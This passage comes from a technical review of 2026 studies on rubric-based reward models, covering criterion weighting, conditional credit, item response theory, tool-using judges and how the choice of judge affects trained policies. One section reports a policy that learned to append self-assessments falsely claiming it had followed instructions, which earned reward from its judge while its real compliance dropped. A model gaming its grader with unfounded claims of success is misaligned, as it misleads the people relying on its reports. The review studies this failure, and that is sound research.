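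The written criteria may therefore be worth keeping even where combining their scores arithmetically does harm. A developer could train on the overall score and collect a verdict on each criterion only for monitoring. Those verdicts would still describe the answers, but they wouldn't explain the reward because it wouldn't be calculated from them.

The conflict may be avoidable. In the grouped version, the judge gave one verdict on several criteria together. The researchers did not try multiplying separate verdicts, which would be as easy to trace as adding them. But separate verdicts may be less accurate than joint ones, and a formula wouldn't fix that.

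When a judge gives graded scores, a criterion's influence on the sum depends on its "gain" as well as its weight. The gain is the difference between the judge's average scores for answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. If two criteria have equal weights and gains of 30 and 10, the first has three times the influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that gains varied widely between criteria, with a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3 for one judge. In ranking tests, a benchmark's official importance weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and did no better in two.

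Equalising the gains, even with the true labels, lowered the share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting extreme scores worked better. This method clips every score to a range between the typical low and high scores in the current group of answers, so that no criterion can dominate. Policies trained on clipped scores averaged 52.2 on WritingBench over three runs, against 45.8 with unclipped scores and 43.3 before training.

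### Weights for overlapping criteria

Adding up criterion scores can also count the same quality twice. Shen and colleagues, who worked out how correlated errors limit a rubric's accuracy, try to prevent this with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD).

1. A language model writes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
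3. Filters remove criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's.
4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the remaining criteria get weights that allow for their correlations.

The weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. The first two each get a weight of $1/\sqrt{1.8}$, or 0.75, and the third gets 1. The overlapping pair's share of the total weight falls from 67% to 60%. Even two near-identical criteria would together count about 1.4 times as much as one, so the method reduces double counting without removing it.

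The weights are optimal only under strong assumptions, mainly that the criteria would all be about equally informative once their correlations were removed. The theory also concerns correlated errors, but the method has no labels, so it measures correlations between the scores themselves. Two criteria may agree because both correctly recognise good answers, and the formula would reduce their weights in that case too.

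On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 55.6% without a rubric to 70.0% with RRD criteria and equal weights, and to 73.3% with the correlation-based weights. Most of the gain therefore came from the criteria. Much of the gain from the criteria seems to depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all the sample answers, accuracy was only 57.4% with equal weights and 62.3% with correlation-based weights. JudgeBench tests knowledge and reasoning, so Gemini's answers may have given the rubric writer information that GPT-4o lacked.

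Shen and colleagues also trained policies on 4,000 real user prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and tested them on BiGGen Bench, a broad set of open-ended tasks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| RRD, weights by a language model | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RRD, correlation-based weights | 82.8 | 71.1 |

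The full method beat the same judge without a rubric by 4.3 and 4.8 points, and the new weights accounted for 1.5 and 2.5 of those points. BiGGen Bench itself grades answers against written criteria, so it might not detect a loss like the one in appropriateness.

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the weights separately by keeping the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed. Replacing a language model's importance ratings with the correlation-based weights changed preference accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. Combining the scores through a hierarchy of criteria didn't help either.

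This is consistent with the large effects in medical training. A preference test uses existing answers, few of which are likely to exploit the scoring rule. During training, a policy generates thousands of new answers and learns to produce the kinds that the rule overrates.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria should count only if another is met. On the Moon prompt, a familiar comparison has little value if the astronomy is wrong, but a weighted sum still gives it full credit. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem false credit propagation. It also applies to penalties, as when a rubric penalises an answer for lacking a medical disclaimer when it gives no medical advice.

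Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw links from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, its adjusted score is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if condition $j$ fails. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. Suppose correct astronomy is a strong prerequisite for the comparison, which scores 0.9. If the astronomy scores 0.1, the comparison's score drops to 0.25. If the astronomy scores 0.9, the comparison keeps 0.83. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of adjusted scores.

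Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, three times for each rule. The scores are averages over tests in medicine, writing and law.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate, no credit if a condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the links, probably because one mistaken verdict on a condition removes credit for everything that depends on it. Stating the conditions in the text of the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's gain without changing the arithmetic. The links also had to make sense, since random links scored 55.8 on HealthBench, against 56.7 for the plain sum and 62.9 for GEAR.

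GEAR's results are some evidence that a traceable reward can also train a better policy, since GEAR keeps a score for each criterion and a formula that connects it to the total. However, all three tests grade by criteria. The comparison also leaves out the untrained policies, so it can't show whether training made answers less appropriate. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers to the weighted sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

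### Rewards from item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where two students with the same number of correct answers may differ in ability because they got different questions right. Yazdani and colleagues apply it to rubrics. A small network reads each criterion and predicts its difficulty $b_j$ and its discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

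$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior belief that most answers are near the average of zero. The network keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

With three criteria of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, equal discrimination of 1 and a standard normal prior, an answer that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, while one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. A sum with equal weights would score both answers the same. In the model, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of poor quality than failing a hard one.

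This breaks ties, but it can make compensation worse. If the hardest criterion is also the critical one, as a decision about urgent care could well be, an answer that misses it now beats one that meets it but misses a minor one. The method assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, so it cannot represent a requirement that nothing else can replace.

With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the share of criteria met was 1.7 points higher on average with the method than with an ordinary weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run, so the 1.7-point gain could partly be chance. The method's answers were shorter in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

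The clearer benefit is efficiency, because the model can estimate which criteria would reveal most about the current answers and send only those to the judge. The Qwen3.5-4B policy trained on half of the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all of them, and each training step took about a quarter less time on the medical and science data.

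## Studies that measure criteria, accuracy and trained policies together

A reward model can be judged by how sensible its criteria are, how accurately it ranks answers, and how good the policies it trains are. Several studies from 2026 measured two or three of these qualities in the same system. Improving one often did little for the others, and sometimes made them worse.

### A judge that can run code

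In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) evaluated the criteria and accuracy of a reward model called ReVeR, and the policies trained with it. Both had worked on Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, the main models they compare it with. ReVeR's generator, like Rubric-RM's, reads only the instruction and writes mandatory hard rules and graded principles. The judge scores each answer separately and can run short Python programs to check requirements such as word limits.

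Each hard rule gets 0 or 1, and each principle gets a score from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles. The principles add less than 1 in total, so they matter only when two answers meet the same number of hard rules. Suppose the Moon rubric has two hard rules, the word limit and the correct astronomy, and one principle, the familiar comparison. If A scores 20 on the principle and B scores 90, A gets 2.20 and B gets 1.89. B can't make up for breaking the limit, however good its comparison. The hard rules are still added up, though, so meeting two minor ones can outweigh failing a vital one.

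Both the generator and the judge are copies of Qwen3.5-4B trained to imitate a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The larger model wrote each rubric without seeing any answers, then scored the better and worse answers separately. Liu and Wang kept a pair only if the better answer scored higher, which left 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. OpenRubrics also filtered its examples by verdict, but its rubric writer had already seen which answer was better.

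ReVeR's accuracy over eleven test sets was 68.1%, compared with 57.0% for the untrained Qwen3.5-4B, 66.3% for Rubric-ARM and 65.8% for RRM-32B, a much larger direct judge. Its lead comes from instruction following, while the 32B direct judges did better on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. ReVeR has a newer base model than Rubric-ARM, so its methods may not explain the whole difference between the two.

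One example shows what the programs add. A user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM generate practically the same criterion for this. Answer A has 16 p's and answer B has 13. ReVeR's judge counts them and prefers A. Rubric-ARM's judge miscounts, despite the correct criterion, and chooses B in all six attempts. In one run it marks only B as meeting the criterion. With the answers in the opposite order, it marks neither as meeting it but rates B as closer.

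### Training the generator for accuracy

Liu and Wang then trained the generator further with GRPO and kept the judge fixed. They gave a rubric a reward of 1 if the judge scored the preferred answer strictly higher when using it, and 0 otherwise. They measured how closely the rubrics matched the expert criteria in RubricBench, and used both versions of ReVeR to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Measure | Before | After |
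|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, eleven test sets | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Rubric fidelity on chat (F1) | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Rubric fidelity on instruction following (F1) | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Policy trained with DPO, average score | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Policy trained with GRPO, average score | 56.6 | 57.4 |

Accuracy rose slightly, fidelity fell by much more, and the trained policies' scores hardly changed. The untrained policy averaged 53.9, so both versions of ReVeR were useful rewards. But Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, and differences of 0.5 and 0.8 points in opposite directions are too small to interpret. The two versions also tied in best-of-N selection among 16 answers, with both reaching 85.1% on IFEval and 60.3% on MulDimIF, a test of instructions with several kinds of constraint.

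Ties explain much of the loss of fidelity. Two answers often get the same verdict on a yes-or-no hard rule but rarely the same score out of 100 on a principle. Since a tie received no reward, the generator learned to write more principles. On instruction-following prompts, hard rules fell from 66.1% of the criteria to 52.5%, and ties fell from 4.1% of pairs to 1.4%. However, after this training, the judge was right on only 46.5% of the instruction-following pairs that principles decided, compared with 77.1% of those that hard rules decided. RightDiff's stated reasons drifted similarly when its training rewarded only the verdict.

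Some of the lost criteria were important, such as a requirement to write entirely in Spanish. Others may have been counted as lost even though a similar criterion was still present. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The matching model accepted a criterion about being organised and easy to follow, but rejected a later one about being clear and organised enough for a beginner. The trained generator also added more examples to its criteria, which made them less likely to match.

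The link between fidelity and accuracy depended on the task. On instruction following, the further-trained version was right on 37.0% of pairs when its rubric matched none of the experts' criteria and on 72.0% when it matched three. On chat, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many criteria the rubric matched. This difference is reasonable, because an instruction such as "write in Spanish" leaves little doubt about what to check, while several different lists of criteria could suit an open question.

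A judge can also reach the correct verdict when its rubric is missing a criterion. In the RubricBench example about 120,000 in savings, the experts wanted the answer to ask for the interest rate. ReVeR's rubric also allowed an answer to assume a rate, provided that it stated the assumption and got the arithmetic right. The judge chose the answer that asked, partly because the other answer gave a total of 337,000 at 3% a year, when the correct total is about 291,000. If the arithmetic had been correct, the two answers would have tied on the hard rules, and only the principles would have separated them. The answer that asked also scored higher on the principles.

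### A policy that vouches for its own answers

Rubric-ARM was the most accurate of the pairwise rubric-based models that Liu and Wang tested, but GRPO training with it produced the worst policy. The average in the table weights IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and Arena-Hard equally. "Strict IFEval" is the share of prompts on which the answer, exactly as written, met every instruction.

| Reward for GRPO | Average | Strict IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Answers claiming compliance |
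|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 53.9 | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 51.8 | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 56 |
| ReVeR | 56.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, generator trained further | 57.4 | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 2 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard but followed instructions less well. It had learned to end some answers with a summary or self-assessment. It did so in 133 of its 541 IFEval answers, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to have met the instructions. On MulDimIF it broke 63% of the rules about capital letters, compared with 4% for the untrained policy. Without style control, it scored highest of the five policies on Arena-Hard, but style control reduces its gain to 2.5 points.

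The additions caused many of the failures. A looser version of IFEval also checks the answer without its first or last line and without bold text, which raises the policy's score by 12.0 points. A reader might therefore find some of these answers better than the strict score suggests.

Liu and Wang suggest that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading the answer, whereas such a claim can't change a program's count. That is plausible, but the lack of tools can't be the whole cause, because Rubric-RM's judge has no tools either and its policy made only one such claim. The training method matters too. With DPO, Rubric-ARM raised strict IFEval to 73.9 and MulDimIF to 54.4. DPO learned from answers that the policy had already written, few of which would have contained such claims, while GRPO let the policy learn to make them during training and earn rewards for them.

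The collapse may also be specific to this run. When Xu and colleagues trained the same initial policy with Rubric-ARM and GRPO, its average IFEval score rose from 77.3 to 81.0. In Liu and Wang's run, it fell from 77.0 to 73.8, although they calculated rewards using the original paper's method.

These training runs used rewards only from rubric-based models. The results show that a more accurate rubric-based model can produce a worse policy, but they don't show how well policies would have performed if trained with a scalar model or direct judge.

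### Ratings, critiques and ties

The methods compared with ReVeR differ in many ways at once. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed one feature of the judging at a time. (They are a different team from those behind RubricBench and *Chasing the Tail*.) Their standard judge considers each criterion in a separate call, writes a critique and then answers true or false. They also tested judges that score from 0 to 10, write the critique after the verdict, omit the critique, or give verdicts on all the criteria in a single "batched" call.

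The researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, in medicine and science, using Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as judges. These combinations make eight settings, each with two test sets, so each change has 16 comparisons. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

The researchers also measured ties in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that receive the same reward, averaged across groups. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from that group because its rewards differ, so the researchers separately counted uniform groups, in which all eight rewards are equal.

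The table compares each change with the standard judge, except that the accuracy entry for critiques compares all three options.

| Change | Policy scored higher | Judge's accuracy | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | Higher in 3 of 8 | Lower in 8 of 8 |
| Critique after the verdict | 12 of 16, equal in 2 | Highest of the three in 5 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 7 of 8 |

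Training with scores from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts produced better policies more often than not, but it didn't make the judge consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy fell in all four settings, yet the policy did better in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy is measured slightly differently for the two formats, because a rating one point off gets 90% credit and a wrong true-or-false verdict gets none.

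The evidence for ratings is also weak. The error bars, of one standard deviation each, overlap in six of the ten wins. If each of the 16 comparisons were a fair coin toss, ratings would still win ten or more about 23% of the time.

These experiments only partly support the argument that rubrics help GRPO by breaking ties. Ratings reduced ties and usually helped. But with the 3B judge, putting the critique after the verdict increased ties in all four settings and still produced better policies in all eight comparisons. In one medical setting with GPT-OSS-20B, removing the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4% and the share of uniform groups from 6.2% to 38.8%. The policy's scores barely differed, at 26.2 against 26.1 on HealthBench and 32.3 against 32.1 on the other test. The tie rates come from one run per setting, but if ties were the main obstacle, a difference that large should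 have changed the policy's scores.

Judges can do well when they write the critique after the verdict, which complicates the claim that written reasons make a judge interpretable. Zhang and colleagues measured consistency by asking another model whether each critique supported its verdict, and found it higher in seven of eight settings when the critique came second. But a model like the 3B judge writes one word after another, so a critique that follows the verdict can't have produced it. High consistency may only mean that the judge is good at justifying what it has already decided. The researchers suggest that writing a critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict, which would explain why the 3B judge benefited most from deciding first.

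Judging all the criteria together takes less compute, but it made the 3B judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and in the middle of the list. In science, the share of uniform groups rose from 4.7% to 25.3% with one policy and from 2.6% to 33.8% with the other. But the effect on the policies was uneven, and one of them scored slightly higher on one of the two science tests.

A check with a 7B policy gave similar results. Ratings won three of four comparisons, late critiques also won three, and batching won two. The comparisons use the best scores among saved checkpoints and have no error bars. Every judge in the study had a rubric, and the tests were also graded by rubric, so the tests could miss a loss of appropriateness like the one in the ProRubric experiments.

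### One rubric, five judges

The choice of judge can matter about as much as whether the policy is trained at all. *Judging the Judges* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical rubrics with five different judges, each giving one overall score. The untrained policy scored 25.7 on the English part of HealthBench.

| Training judge | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 |
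| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |

The gap between the best and worst judges is 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.9 points that the worst judge added. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini may have scored well partly because GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them, that policy dropped to 30.8, while the one trained with DeepSeek stayed at 33.2.

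In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B trained a better medical policy than GPT-4o-mini, but here GPT-4o-mini trained the better one. Length may have contributed, because 97% of the answers from the GPT-OSS-120B policy reached 4,000 characters. On a sample with a tighter length limit, that policy scored 20.8, below the untrained policy's 26.6. A length penalty during training roughly halved the length of the GPT-4o-mini policy's answers without lowering its score.

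In science, the five policies scored between 34.5% and 40.6% on half of GPQA-Diamond. But these scores depend on the order of the answer choices, and when the researchers averaged over ten orders on the full test, the range narrowed to 36.1% to 38.4%, with the untrained model at 37.0%. The choice of judge therefore has a clear effect in medicine and perhaps very little in science.

The researchers also combined two judges. Averaging the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek gave 30.7 on HealthBench, between the results for each judge alone. The best method gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, it reached 36.4, or 35.5 when GLM regraded the answers. In related runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of the strong disagreements, so ignoring those answers probably removed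 much undeserved credit.

Only one arm clearly had no rubric. In that arm, Gemini compared pairs of answers by general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and the trained policy scored 24.6 on the sample, below the untrained policy. When Gemini scored answers separately with a rubric, the policy reached 31.0. The poor result without a rubric may come more from Gemini's pairwise judging than from the missing criteria, since another pairwise Gemini arm scored only 17.2. However, the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the judge in that second arm saw the rubric.

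*QUBRIC* (2026) found less difference between judges. With the prompts and rubrics fixed, policies trained with a 32B judge were about as good as those trained with a 235B judge or a leading proprietary model, Claude Sonnet. The Sonnet judge tended to reward longer answers. The researchers argue that a judge's general ability matters less than how reliably it applies the given rubric and how well it tells answers apart.

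### The cost of written judgments

Rubric rewards take a lot of compute. With eight criteria and 16 answers per prompt, judging each criterion separately takes 128 calls to the judge, while giving each answer one overall score takes 16. Judging all eight criteria in one call per answer also takes 16 calls, but Zhang and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy.

Another way to save time is to use a judge that generates no text. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attached a simple classifier, called a probe, to Qwen3-1.7B. The language model processes the answer and one criterion, and the probe uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. On science questions, the probe's verdicts matched GPT-4o's much better than an ordinary 8B judge's did (macro-F1 of 83.5 against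 60.9).

The probe was more accurate than the 8B judge and also trained the better policy. The policy's rubric score rose from 23.2 to 64.3 with the probe and to 59.4 with the 8B judge, which needed 10.7 times as much judging time. However, only the probe had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. The total score can still be traced to the criteria because the probe gives a separate probability for each one, but it doesn't explain those probabilities.

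*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentGRM, a judge that reads a rubric and two answers and picks the better one. It reasons in a short series of internal vectors instead of words. Rubric-RM, trained from the same base model on the same data, writes about 580 to 720 tokens (words or parts of words) per judgment, while LatentGRM takes 64 to 79 steps. With a majority vote over five judgments, LatentGRM was 6.1 to 7.0 times as fast as Rubric-RM and had an average accuracy of 69.0%, against 68.1% for Rubric-RM.

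LatentGRM reasons in vectors that people can't read, but there is good evidence that the criteria affect its verdicts. Yuan and colleagues rewrote one criterion in each of 398 rubrics so that it favoured a particular answer. On average, this raised the log-odds of that answer by 4.58, equivalent to multiplying the odds by almost 100. A rewording with the same meaning had a much smaller effect. The researchers then gave the model the original rubric together with the vectors it had produced under the altered one. The log-odds still rose by 2.75, so the vectors carried information about the criterion.

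A second model translates the vectors back into a written evaluation. It recovered the original verdicts on individual criteria almost perfectly, with a macro-F1 of 98.9, compared with 40.2 for a version given only the rubric and the answers. But the vectors in this test were made by compressing evaluations that a teacher model had already written, so the result shows that the text survives compression. It does not show that the translation accurately explains a judgment LatentGRM reaches by itself.

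Writing an evaluation before naming a winner may not make a single judgment more accurate. Using the same data, Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge that reads the rubric and names a winner without writing an evaluation. With one vote, this judge averaged 69.8% across four test sets, against 67.4% for Rubric-RM, though it did worse on the difficult chat pairs. With five votes, Rubric-RM was slightly ahead, at 72.1% against 71.8%. They did not train policies with any of these judges, so it is unknown whether the written evaluation would matter more in policy training.
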